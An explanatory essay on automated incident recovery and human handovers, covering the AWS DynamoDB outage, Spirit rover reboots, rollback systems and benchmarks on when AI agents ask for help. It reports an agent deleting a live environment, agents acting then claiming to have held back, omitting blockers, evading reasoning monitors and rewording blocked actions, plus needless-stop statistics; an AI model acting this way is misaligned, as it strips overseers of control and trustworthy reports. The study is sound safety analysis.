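On 19 and 20 October 2025, faults in AWS's Northern Virginia region disrupted customers for fourteen and a half hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* begins its account with a fault in software whose functions include recovery.

DynamoDB is a database service on which many other AWS services depend. Programs find it through DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses. AWS updates these DNS records automatically to add capacity and to route traffic around broken hardware. A program called the DNS Planner writes plans listing which load balancers should receive traffic. Three copies of a second program, the DNS Enactor, apply the plans independently, so that the others can continue if one fails. Late on 19 October, two of them interfered with each other:

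1. The first Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use and began to apply it, but ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans, and the second Enactor quickly applied one of them everywhere.
3. The second Enactor then started a clean-up that deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
4. At the same time, the first Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its check was out of date by then.
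5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and all the addresses disappeared from the record.

At 11:48 PM, programs could no longer find DynamoDB. The deletion had also left the records in an inconsistent state that prevented any Enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair them by hand. They identified the problem at 12:38 AM and had restored the records by 2:25 AM.

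A second check at the moment of writing would have stopped the old plan. AI agents need this check even more because minutes may pass between when they read a system's state and when they change it. In the shop's first incident, the agent began reading logs at 14:04 and rolled back the release at 14:09. If an engineer had installed a fix at 14:07, the rollback could have removed it.

The next problem was a backlog of recovery work. EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers, keeps a lease on each physical machine. It confirms each lease every few minutes with a check that depends on DynamoDB. During the DynamoDB outage, these leases gradually expired. Running virtual servers kept working, but EC2 couldn't start new ones on a machine without a lease.

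When DynamoDB came back at 2:25 AM, the lease manager tried to renew the leases across the whole region. There were so many that leases timed out before it could finish, which added more attempts to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse", and it fits the definition of a metastable failure. The engineers had no established recovery procedure. After trying several remedies, they limited incoming work at 4:14 AM and restarted selected lease managers, which emptied the queues. All the leases were back by 5:28 AM.

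EC2 then had a backlog of network settings to send to new virtual servers. The health-check system put some of these servers into service before their settings had arrived, so healthy servers alternately failed and passed their checks, and load balancers kept removing and restoring them. This flapping overloaded the health-check system, and the resulting delays triggered an automatic failover that took more capacity out of service.

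AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 AM. Engineers switched off automatic failover at 9:36 AM, which returned all the healthy capacity to service and ended the connection errors. They switched it back on at 2:09 PM, after EC2 had recovered. The original fault took a little over two and a half hours to repair, but its after-effects lasted almost twelve more.

Other repair programs relied on assumptions that were no longer true. Redshift, a service for analysing data, automatically replaces a machine whose login credentials have expired. It started these replacements while EC2 couldn't provide new machines, which left some customers' clusters stuck partway through a replacement and unable to answer queries. AWS finished restoring the clusters at 4:05 AM the next day. A repair program should check that a new machine is available before it starts replacing an old one.

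AWS announced several changes:

- It disabled the DNS Planner and Enactors worldwide until it had fixed the race and added protection against wrong plans.
- It is adding a velocity control that limits how much capacity one load balancer can remove during a failover caused by failed health checks.
- It is building tests that exercise the recovery of EC2's leases.
- It will limit incoming work in the system that sends out network settings according to the length of the queue.

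These changes address each stage of the outage, but the account predates any results from them.

### Removing servers that still work

A wrong diagnosis can start a similar cycle without a backlog. Farahbakhsh and colleagues describe an incident on a commercial gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users. A cluster manager kept a minimum number of servers active. If a server stopped sending it regular signals, called heartbeats, the manager put that server to sleep and woke another.

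After some servers crashed, the rest became overloaded and began to miss heartbeats. The manager treated them as broken, put them to sleep and woke others to replace them. Servers went to sleep almost at once but took much longer to wake, so each repair first reduced capacity. When the replacements were ready, they became overloaded too. The cycle continued even after the crashed servers had recovered.

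The proposed fix changes only the timing. The manager wakes a replacement first and waits before putting the old server to sleep. The wait must be longer than the time needed to wake a server plus the heartbeat timeout, so if these are five minutes and one minute, it must be more than six minutes. By then, all pending replacements will have arrived, and if the overloaded server has started sending heartbeats again, the manager doesn't need to remove it.

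Farahbakhsh and colleagues prove that their redesigned manager restores the minimum number of active servers after a temporary wave of crashes. The proof assumes that overload ends as soon as enough servers are active. A backlog would break that assumption, so the new timing should be combined with a way to reduce load.

### The Kiro outage

In December 2025 an interruption affected AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS. The Financial Times reported on 19 February 2026 that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had caused it. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* cites the newspaper as saying that engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without intervening, and that the interruption lasted 13 hours. TechTarget quotes an anonymous source from the Financial Times report, who said Kiro had decided that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment".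 According to The Decoder's summary, the newspaper also reported that the AI tools had the same permissions as the people operating them, and that the engineers didn't need a second person's approval.

Amazon replied the next day that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. It called the event brief and extremely limited, affecting one service in one of its 39 regions, and said no customers had contacted it about the interruption. It argued that the misconfigured role could have caused the same problem with any developer tool or a manual change. Amazon also denied the newspaper's report of a second AI-related outage. It has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, among other safeguards.

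The accounts differ on the length of the interruption and on blame, but Amazon's explanation is compatible with the reported deletion, because an agent can both choose a destructive repair and have permissions it shouldn't have. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the environment, but an engineer might have hesitated before deleting a live service to fix a smaller fault. A company that relies on that hesitation as a safeguard loses it when it gives an agent an engineer's permissions.

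The dispute continued in March. Fortune (2026) reports that internal Amazon documents seen by CNBC and the Financial Times had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone removed the reference before a meeting. Amazon responded that only one of those incidents involved AI, and that AI didn't cause it. Without a published technical report on the Kiro case, outsiders can't tell how much the agent's judgement contributed.

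Deleting and recreating an environment can be a reasonable repair if the company has complete instructions for rebuilding it. Deleting it first is still risky, because the service is down until the rebuild succeeds. Building and testing the new environment before moving traffic to it would keep the old one available if the rebuild failed.

### The Spirit rover's reboots

On 21 January 2004, seventeen days after landing on Mars, NASA's rover Spirit stopped sending usable data. Reeves and Neilson, in *The Mars Rover Spirit FLASH Anomaly*, trace the problem to the rover's file storage. The software kept an index of the stored files in working memory, and deleting a file didn't reduce the memory the index needed. When the index used up the available memory, the program that was saving a file froze.

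A health monitor on the rover Spirit detected that a program had frozen and restarted the computer, as its designers intended. But the computer rebuilt the same index each time it started, so the next attempt to save a file froze the program again. The computer alternated between two copies of its software at each restart, but both used the same storage. By the time controllers regained command, Spirit had rebooted more than 130 times, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Rover Has Spirit but Not Enough Memory*.

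The reboots and the frozen program took away much of what the engineers needed to rescue the rover. Restarts cut off radio sessions, sometimes before the rover had sent any data. The frozen program blocked access to the recorded data that would have shown what was wrong. It also kept the rover from shutting down for the night, so the electronics stayed on and drained the batteries. The restarts and failed attempts to use the storage then corrupted some of the stored files.

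Two features saved the mission. First, the computer waited before each repeated restart, for 15 minutes, then another 15, then an hour, to give people time to intervene. On the third day of the emergency, one radio session fell within an hour-long wait, and its data revealed the reboot loop. Second, the rover's hardware could process a command to start the software without the file storage, even while the software was failing. The engineers sent this command the day after that session and had to resend it every morning until they had cleared the storage. Normal scientific work resumed on the rover's thirty-third Martian day.

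AWS's engineers also had to repair some internal tools before they could continue the recovery, and customers couldn't open support cases for almost three hours. The support website had moved to another region as designed, but a subsystem that supplied account information was returning invalid answers. AWS had designed the website to bypass that subsystem if it didn't respond, but not if it gave invalid answers. A shop that sends alerts through the same network as its payments could similarly lose its alerts when that network fails.

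An AI agent's notes from earlier incidents are also persistent data. If the agent reloads a wrong diagnosis from them every time it starts, restarting it won't lead to a better repair.

### Undoing repairs that make things worse

STRATUS, a system of AI agents for repairing cloud services, follows the rule that no completed repair may leave the service worse than before. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, measure how bad a state is with the score

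μ = w₁A + w₂V + w₃L

where A is the number of alerts, V is the number of broken service commitments, and L is the number of unhealthy machines. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive, and a complete outage has an infinite score.

Before a repair, the system records its current state. An agent then runs a plan of at most 20 commands. If the score, where higher is worse, is no higher afterwards than before, the system keeps the change. Otherwise, a separate undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the most recent. In one example, moving work off a machine raises the score from 12 to 18 and then lowers it to 9, so the system keeps the change. In another, a bad software image raises the score from 15 to 30, so the system restores the earlier state and the score returns to 15.

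The rule requires every command to be reversible. STRATUS therefore rejects destructive commands or replaces them, for example by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. It also lets only one agent change the system at a time, which would have prevented a race like the one between AWS's Enactors.

Chen and colleagues tested the value of undoing failed repairs on 13 problems from AIOpsLab, a set of simulated cloud failures:

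| Method | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 2 of 13 (15.4%) | 73 seconds |
| Repeated attempts without undo | 3 of 13 (23.1%) | 1,222 seconds |
| Repeated attempts with undo | 9 of 13 (69.2%) | 812 seconds |

Retrying helped much more when each attempt started from the original state. This suggests that a system can be allowed more attempts when it can undo each one (STRATUS allows nine retries). But the test covered only 13 problems and used GPT-4o, a 2024 model far weaker than current ones. A better model might need fewer attempts. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a research review, finds that the evidence for rollback and similar practices in AI agents comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

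The proof that the score never rises above its starting value applies before and after each repair but not during it, so customers would experience the state with a score of 30 until the undo finished. The proof also assumes that only the agents change the system, but a real fault can spread while an agent is reading logs. The score includes only what the system measures, so a double charge that raises no alert doesn't affect it, and rolling back the software won't refund the customer. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo remains difficult when a repair involves outside systems.

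The choice of weights can also let harmful changes through. Suppose all three weights are 1 and a faulty health check raises an alert for a healthy server. Taking the server out of service removes one alert and adds one unhealthy machine, so the score stays the same and the rule allows the change. The agent could repeat this with one server after another until the remaining servers were overloaded.

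### Limiting how much a repair can remove

A cap on removed capacity, like Autopilot's limit on simultaneous repairs, would close that gap. If the shop has ten payment servers that can each handle 15 payments a minute, it needs seven of them to handle 100 payments a minute, so automation may remove at most three. If a fourth server fails its health check, the system should leave it in service and call a person.

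Many failed checks at once are also a reason to doubt the checks. Suppose each server is independently broken 1% of the time, and the health-check system is wrong about all of them for one hour a year. At any moment, a faulty health-check system is then more than fifty times as likely as four or more broken servers. A bad release could break several servers at once, but removing four would leave only enough capacity for 90 payments a minute, and retries could then overload the rest. The cap on removals should depend on traffic, because the shop could safely remove more servers at three in the morning.

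### Saving evidence and freezing the automation

Restarts, reinstallations and rollbacks can erase the evidence an engineer needs to diagnose a fault. The shop's agent should copy the logs, settings and list of waiting payments to separate storage before each repair. The copying needs a time limit, perhaps ten seconds, so it doesn't delay an urgent repair. If there is spare capacity, the agent can also take one failing server out of service and leave it untouched for the engineer. The Spirit team recovered recordings from the first day of trouble, but would have lost them if an automatic repair had erased the storage first.

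The shop's lockout keeps the agent from starting new repairs, but the agent may already have commands in a queue. The monitor should cancel those commands, or the engineer may have to work against the agent, as Hochstein fears. If the agent is halfway through a repair, the system should either undo the completed steps before handing over control or give the engineer a list of them.

The AWS outage is good evidence for freezing automation, since the connection errors ended when engineers turned off automatic failover. But this also removed protection against real failures for more than four and a half hours. The shop's lockout should therefore not disable the simple script that stops card payments, and the monitor should show the engineer which automatic functions are off.

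## Can an AI agent tell when to ask for help?

In the shop's second incident, the agent never asked for help. It used up its recovery budget, and the monitor called the engineer. If the agent had realised after the failed rollback that it didn't understand the fault, it could have asked whether anything was wrong at the card processor and skipped two useless repairs. In tests published in 2026, agents often missed moments when they should have asked for help, and many of the questions they did ask didn't help them.

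### Three sources of the signal

The signal to call a human can come from a fixed rule, from the agent's own judgement, or from an outside check of what the agent does.

| Source | Example in the shop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Page the engineer after three failed repairs | Problems that the designers didn't foresee, or that change nothing the shop measures |
| Agent's judgement | The agent reports that two logs contradict each other | Mistakes that the agent doesn't recognise as mistakes |
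| Outside check | A program compares the shop's orders with the processor's list of charges | Mistakes for which there is no independent record |

Silent failures are the hardest case for all of them. When the shop charges a customer twice without producing an error, a rule that counts errors misses it. The agent will find the double charge only if it has some reason to look. The comparison with the processor's list finds it, but only after the customer has paid twice.

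An outside check also removed the silent failures in Babu and Agrawal's tests, but it compared results with known correct answers, which the shop won't have for a diagnosis. A second language model could review the agent's diagnosis, but it may accept the same wrong explanation if it reads the same misleading logs.

### When is a question worth its cost?

Suppose the agent believes that a customer has paid twice and is about to refund £200. If it is wrong, the shop loses the £200. Somebody in the payments team could check first, which would take £5 worth of their time. With p as the chance of a mistake, L as the loss and c as the cost of asking, the agent should ask when

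p × L > c

The threshold here is 5/200, or 2.5%.

If a mistake costs £200 and asking a human costs £5, an agent that puts the chance of a mistake at 1% expects to lose £2 by going ahead, so it doesn't ask. If the true chance is 10%, going ahead loses £20 on average, four times the cost of asking. The agent weighed the expected loss against the cost of asking correctly, but its estimate of the risk was too low.

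The rule therefore depends on calibration, which is how well stated probabilities match what happens. If an agent is well calibrated, about one in a hundred of the refunds it rates as 1% risky will be wrong. A company can test this by having a person check 100 such refunds. If the agent's rating is right, there will probably be no more than three mistakes, whereas a true rate of 10% would produce about ten. The person has to check every refund in the sample, because a wrong refund raises no alarm and the log records it as a success.

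If an agent always understates the risk by the same factor, the company can correct its ratings by multiplying them, but it can't fix ratings that fail to separate risky cases from safe ones. Suppose half the refunds carry no risk and the other half a 20% risk, but the agent gives them all the same rating. Going ahead without asking costs an average of £20 per refund, and always asking costs £5. An agent that could tell them apart would ask only about the risky half, which would lower the average cost to £2.50 per refund.

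The rule is much older than AI agents. In 1970 C. K. Chow analysed pattern-recognition machines that could reject an unclear character instead of guessing. The best policy was to reject a character whenever the probability of its most likely reading fell below a certain level, which depended on how bad an error was compared with a rejection. Later work on "learning to defer" also accounted for human mistakes, by training systems to pass on the cases that a person was more likely to get right. If the payments team is wrong in 1% of its checks, for example, the agent's threshold for asking rises from 2.5% to 3.5%.

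KnowNo, a 2023 method from Princeton and Google DeepMind, lets robots that plan with a language model decide when to ask for help. The model lists several possible next steps and gives each a score. Using example situations with known answers, the researchers find a cutoff that the right step passes in, say, 90% of cases. The robot then keeps every step that passes the cutoff. If only one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person. This way of setting the cutoff, called conformal prediction, works even with poorly calibrated scores, because bad scores just lead to more questions. But the 90% rate holds only if new situations resemble the examples, which may not be true of a new kind of fault.

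*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) extends the rule to agents on longer tasks. A weaker model keeps updating its estimated chance of success and passes the task to a stronger model when the expected benefit exceeds the cost. In simulations, the method failed when the estimates were badly calibrated. The paper leaves open whether current language models' uncertainty signals are good enough.

### Missed requests

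Most recent benchmarks don't ask agents for probabilities. They hide something the agent needs and record whether it asks.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) adds three to five gaps to each of 300 programming and database tasks. One task asks for the number of "quick pit stops" in a set of motor races but doesn't define "quick". Agents can ask a simulated human questions, but it supplies a missing fact only if the question is about that fact. In the table, a missed request is a gap that the agent never asked about, and a needless request is a question that matched none of the gaps.

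| Model | Database tasks: missed | Database tasks: needless | Programming tasks: missed | Programming tasks: needless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.8% | 45.7% | 65.4% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.8% | 64.4% | 63.8% | 52.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.3% | 45.7% | 73.0% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 44.7% | 76.5% | 43.5% |

The models could do most of the tasks when given all the facts, but they often failed to get missing facts by asking. With everything supplied, they solved 86 to 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three tries. When they had to ask for some of the facts, they solved 5 to 39%. On the programming tasks, the rate fell from 67–85% to 1–9%.

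The reasons for not asking differed between models. The GPT models mostly acted on wrong beliefs and so rarely saw a reason to ask. Claude Opus 4.6 more often noticed the problem. In 45% of one class of its failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway. A better sense of uncertainty wouldn't have helped in those cases, because the agent had already recognized that it was stuck.

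These models date from early 2026, but a newer benchmark found much the same problem in more recent models. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave four models 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles and assigning staff. A simulated operator knew facts missing from the agent's records, for example that one vehicle had to be back by 10:00. They modelled the operator's replies on 79 sessions with 19 real people.

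GPT-6.1 Sol did best, but its first plan was impossible to carry out in 58% of tasks. GLM-5.3 Flash asked fewer than one question per task and failed in 98%. When given every fact at the start, the four models failed in only 5 to 28%. The three models that regularly asked questions still missed about half of the facts that would have changed the best plan. The test is harsher than most workplaces in one way, because the operator ignores open questions such as "any other constraints?", which a helpful engineer would answer.

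Agents also have to stop when a problem comes up partway through a task. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should go ahead with one task but refuse or ask about the other, where a single change makes going ahead wrong. Across 17 models, agents correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks they should go ahead with and 59.1% of those they should not. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs, compared with at most 25% for acting at random.

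The agents did best when they lacked a suitable tool, getting an average of 67% of pairs correct, and worst when two sources contradicted each other, getting 28%. The low score is a concern for detecting silent failures, because a contradiction may be the only trace they leave. In the shop, the order list would show one payment and the processor's list would show two.

The agents were also no more careful when an action would change something. They stopped correctly in 58.5% of those cases, compared with 61.8% of cases where they only had to write a report. Under the decision rule, an agent should be quicker to ask when the potential loss is larger, but these agents showed no sign of that.

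In 74% of the failures that arose partway through a task, the agent had already received the warning sign in a tool's output and carried on, so more information wouldn't have prevented most failures of this kind.

### Needless requests

In Trinh and colleagues' test, between 43% and 74% of the questions counted as needless. That probably overstates the problem, because even a sensible question counted as needless if it didn't match a planned gap.

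Tang and colleagues use a better measure, calculating how much the agent could lose by not knowing each hidden fact. If the same plan is best whatever the fact turns out to be, asking about it is worthless, however relevant it seems. In one task, a sweet factory has to choose a blend of ingredients, and the prices of two syrups have changed. Both changes reduce the profit, but only one alters the best blend, so only that price is worth asking about.

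Many of the facts that mattered had a lookalike, a similar fact that did not matter. In the shop's second incident, the answer to "Is the card processor slow today?" would have changed the repair, but the answer to "Is the processor planning maintenance next month?" would not. The three models that asked regularly learned 39 to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32 to 41% of the lookalikes, so they were only slightly better than chance at choosing questions. On most of the larger tasks, they showed no useful preference for the facts that mattered. GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions per task on those tasks and learned only 37% of what it needed. Telling an agent to ask more questions is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

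Liu and colleagues' results put an upper limit of about 19% on needless stops, because some of the failures to act had other causes. The balance between acting and stopping varies a lot by model. Gemini 3.1 Pro acted correctly in 90.5% of cases and stopped correctly in 65.4%, while Claude Opus 4.7's rates were 76.5% and 79.0%. Their combined scores were almost identical, but their different mixes of errors would cost a company different amounts.

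If 10 of every 100 refunds need a human, and each missed request for help costs £200 and each needless question £5, Opus 4.7's pattern of errors would cost about £565 per 100 refunds and Gemini 3.1 Pro's about £767. If only 2 in 100 need a human, the costs would be £207 and £191, making Gemini, which asks for help less often, slightly cheaper. These estimates count every failure to act as a needless question.

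Training can reduce both kinds of error. Trinh and colleagues trained a fairly small model, Qwen3 32B, with a reward of 0.3 for each question about a real gap, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and a final reward for the share of gaps found. After training, the model missed fewer gaps, and a smaller share of its questions were needless. Training on either database or programming tasks also improved its questions on the other, which suggests that it had learned something more general than a list of typical gaps.

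### When the agent stops but doesn't report it

An agent can make the right decision and still leave the human uninformed. In 17.8% of the runs where Liu and colleagues' agents should have stopped, the agents held back but never said so or explained why. This causes no direct harm, but no one knows that the work is unfinished. In another 2.6%, the agents acted anyway and then claimed to have held back. An engineer who read only the final message would have believed the claim, so the researchers also checked the record of commands.

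OpenAI found a related problem in its newest models in November 2026. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests the models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this under "Blocker Deception". Added instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. The two models performed much like the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests, so a newer model isn't necessarily better at reporting what went wrong.

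An omission like this hides the failure. Suppose the shop's agent can't open last month's refund file and writes that it found no duplicate refunds. The engineer has no reason to look further. Instructions to report obstacles are easy to add and worth using, but they rely on the same agent that left out the obstacle. The program that runs the agent can also attach a list of every failed command to the report, whatever the agent writes.

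Good behaviour in tests may not carry over fully to ordinary work either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes two other findings from the system card. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. An outside check should therefore rely mainly on the agent's commands and their results.

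### Questions in everyday use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looks at real work with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Across 500,000 sessions, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it.

Claude stopped most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Another 21% of stops were to gather diagnostic information or test results, 13% to clarify a vague request, 12% to get missing passwords or access, and 11% to get approval before acting. People most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). In some of those cases, Claude probably should have asked first.

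The study is good evidence that Claude adjusts to difficulty, which a fixed rule wouldn't do without some measure of difficulty. It can't show how often Claude failed to ask for help when it should have, because there is no record of the questions it didn't ask. Anthropic also warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features may affect the numbers. Claude itself classified the reasons. The sessions were also interactive, with a user who could step in, so the conditions were very different from those of an agent running a payment service overnight.

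### How far to trust the agent's judgement

The best argument for relying on the agent is that it comes across things no rule covers, such as a note in a settings file warning that a restart will interrupt the monthly accounts. In Trinh and colleagues' database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% from the task description alone. A rule that screens requests before work begins would also miss most of the gaps, because they aren't visible at that point.

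However, a failing component shouldn't be the only judge of its own failure. The belief that leads an agent to a wrong repair also makes it confident in that repair, so the shop can't rely on the agent's confidence to catch such mistakes. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as filling routine gaps itself, asking when the answer could change the outcome, and waiting for a reply on consequential decisions. This is close to the decision rule, but the agent still has to judge which decisions are consequential, and it won't wait for a reply if it mistakes the live order database for a test copy.

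Some coding agents now have a separate check on their actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an automated reviewer that allows safe actions and blocks risky ones, leaving Claude to look for another approach. In the company's tests, the reviewer caught more dangerous commands than people approving actions by hand. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, agrees that it is better than constant approval requests but points out that it would still have allowed the dangerous action in 11% of cases.

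Such a check needn't interrupt people much. Cursor, whose coding tool has a similar reviewer, reports that only about 7% of chats with the reviewer on lead to an interruption. The reviewer explains each block to the agent, which can often find a safer way to do the job. But the agent might instead keep rewording a bad action until one version passes, so in the shop, three blocks on the same task should be a reason to page the engineer.

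An agent and an outside check can work together if either can call a human and neither can cancel the other's call. Suppose the agent handles 1,000 refunds, of which 50 are wrong. It asks a human about 30 of the wrong ones and about 95 correct ones. The check reviews the rest, catches 16 of the 20 remaining mistakes, and flags 17 correct refunds. This saves £3,200 and costs £165 in extra questions. If the check misses most of the mistakes the agent misses and catches only 4, it still saves £800 and costs £105. Letting the agent overrule the check could lose most of that saving.

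The weight given to the agent's own estimate should depend on the size of the possible loss. If asking a human costs £5, the agent may issue a £200 refund alone when its risk of error is below 2.5%. About 120 verified refunds without a mistake would give the shop 95% confidence that the risk is that low. If a mistake could corrupt the order records and cost £20,000, the threshold falls to 0.025%. The shop would then need about 12,000 verified actions without a mistake, and would have to start the count again whenever it changed the model.

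A fixed rule should require the agent to ask before risking a loss of that size, however confident it is. The rule may not add many questions, since only 0.8% of the actions in Anthropic's sample of almost a million agent actions across its customers appeared to be irreversible.

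## What if the humans are not ready to take over?

An engineer who has accepted control may still not understand what is happening, and even a well-prepared team can fail if hundreds of systems need help at once. Training and a good handover message help an unprepared engineer but do little for an overloaded team, because how long each system waits for help depends on how many systems can fail together and how many people are on duty.

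### The out-of-the-loop problem

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the parts that the designers don't know how to automate, which are often the hardest. Operators also get less practice, because the automation now does the routine work that used to maintain their skills.

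Bainbridge cited research showing that even motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. The person who takes over needs to know how the plant reached its present state. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an engineer paged at three in the morning doesn't get that time.

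Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person, may require the most spending on training. If the shop's agent fixes 990 of 1,000 incidents a year and five engineers share the rest, each engineer handles two difficult incidents a year.

In an experiment by Endsley and Kiris (1995), people made navigation decisions with an expert system at one of several levels of automation, from none to full, and then had to continue without it when it failed. Those who had relied on the automation took longer to decide after the failure, an example of what researchers call the out-of-the-loop performance problem. They had still noticed the basic information but understood less of what it meant. The loss was smaller at the intermediate levels, where people still took part in the decisions. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from actively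 working on a problem to passively watching the system's solution.

This gives the shop a reason to let engineers handle some routine incidents. At the earlier prices, an incident costs £1,500 if the engineer repairs it and £720 if the agent tries first, so 20 practice incidents a year would add about £15,600. The shop could reduce that by choosing slow faults during working hours. Handover drills are another way to keep engineers in practice.

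### How long does a takeover take?

Most measurements of takeover times come from cars that drive themselves until they reach a limit and then ask the driver to resume. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on these takeovers. It measures takeover time from the request to the driver's first conscious input, usually turning the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%.

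An analysis of 520 average takeover times, each from a group of drivers, found a mean of 2.72 seconds and a range of 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021), which uses the same data, reports that only one of these averages was above 8.7 seconds. Individual times vary more. In a study by Eriksson and Stanton (2017), drivers under no time pressure took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over.

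The experiments that Liang and colleagues list also show a wide spread within each group:

| Drivers and situation | Mean takeover time | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| All ages, watching a video, urgent, light traffic | 1.88 s | 0.80 s |
| Young, no other task, urgent, light traffic | 2.58 s | 0.97 s |
| Young, no other task, urgent, heavy traffic | 3.52 s | 1.17 s |
| Young, reading, not urgent, light traffic | 3.61 s | 1.79 s |
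| Older, reading, not urgent, light traffic | 4.33 s | 1.84 s |

Many studies give drivers seven seconds. That looks generous for the last group, whose mean is 4.33 seconds, but takeover times usually have a long tail of slow responses. If this group's times follow a log-normal distribution, a common shape for such data, about one driver in twelve needs more than seven seconds and one in a hundred needs more than ten. (Some of them would probably hurry in an emergency.)

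A driver's first input is also only the start of a takeover. In one study, drivers who had seven seconds still understood the traffic around them poorly. Liang and colleagues therefore propose a time budget equal to the predicted takeover time plus a buffer. In the studies they compared, drivers took 2.65 seconds on average to respond, but the recommended budgets left another 6 seconds. A much longer warning isn't necessarily better, because drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm.

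Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, studied takeovers on real roads by drivers who were supposed to be supervising the whole time. In 2,031 of these takeovers, the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of them, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. Where the driver braked, the danger peaked on average about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off. Some of this would happen whoever was driving, since a closing gap keeps shrinking until the brakes take effect. Even so, a safety system should keep monitoring after a person takes control.

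An engineer who has accepted a page, like a driver who has put a hand on the wheel, may not yet be in control, so the shop's log should also record when the engineer first does something that helps. The average of these times is enough for estimating costs, but the slowest times show whether the safe state lasts long enough. Suppose the shop can hold unpaid orders for two hours, and engineers restore payments in 15 minutes on average but take more than two hours one time in a hundred. A company with 1,000 such emergencies a year would exceed the two-hour limit about ten times.

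### Air France flight 447

The crew of Air France flight 447 took over quickly, but the aircraft still crashed. The following account comes from the 2012 final report of the BEA, France's air accident investigator.

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 was cruising over the Atlantic at 35,000 feet. The captain had gone to rest a few minutes earlier, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. When ice blocked the airspeed probes, the autopilot disconnected. One co-pilot announced within about two seconds that he had the controls, which was an excellent result by the usual measure, takeover time.

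He then pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and was stalling about a minute after the autopilot disconnected. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the disconnection, when the aircraft was already falling, and had to work out what was happening. Nobody in the cockpit identified the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

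The computers had disconnected the autopilot because the airspeed readings disagreed, but no display clearly showed the pilots this. They saw messages about the functions they had lost and had to work out the cause themselves. Later, the measured speed fell so low that the computers rejected it as invalid, which silenced the stall warning. When the co-pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speed became valid again and the warning came back. The co-pilots had also not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed.

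Other A330 and A340 crews had lost their airspeed readings in cruise and kept control, so the fault was survivable. The handover gave these pilots control within seconds but did not give them the one fact that would have explained the situation.

### What a handover message should contain

A handover message has to give the engineer the recent history that Bainbridge's operators picked up before their shift. In the shop's second incident, it could read:

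> Card payments stopped at 14:22, after starting to time out at 14:04. Orders are saved as unpaid and will keep until 16:22. Customers may have paid twice. A rollback had no effect, and a restart helped for one minute. Timeouts got worse after the connection limit was doubled, and the limit is still doubled. The card processor has not been checked. The first decision is whether the checkout page's retries should stay off. You can take control by pressing Accept.

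The message starts with the safe state and its deadline so that the engineer immediately knows how much time there is to think. It lists each repair with its result and shows that the last one is still in place. It also lists what the agent didn't check, which in this case is where the fault was.

The message leaves out the agent's theory of the cause. An engineer who reads a fluent but wrong explanation first may spend ten minutes looking in the payment service. The theory could go on a second page, with the evidence for and against it.

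The best evidence for structured handovers comes from medicine. Starmer and colleagues (2014) studied nine children's hospitals before and after they introduced a standard format for handing patients over between doctors. The format covers how ill the patient is, a summary, a list of actions and plans for what might go wrong. The receiving doctor then repeats the main points. Medical errors fell by 23%, but the programme also included training and observation, so the format may not explain the whole reduction.

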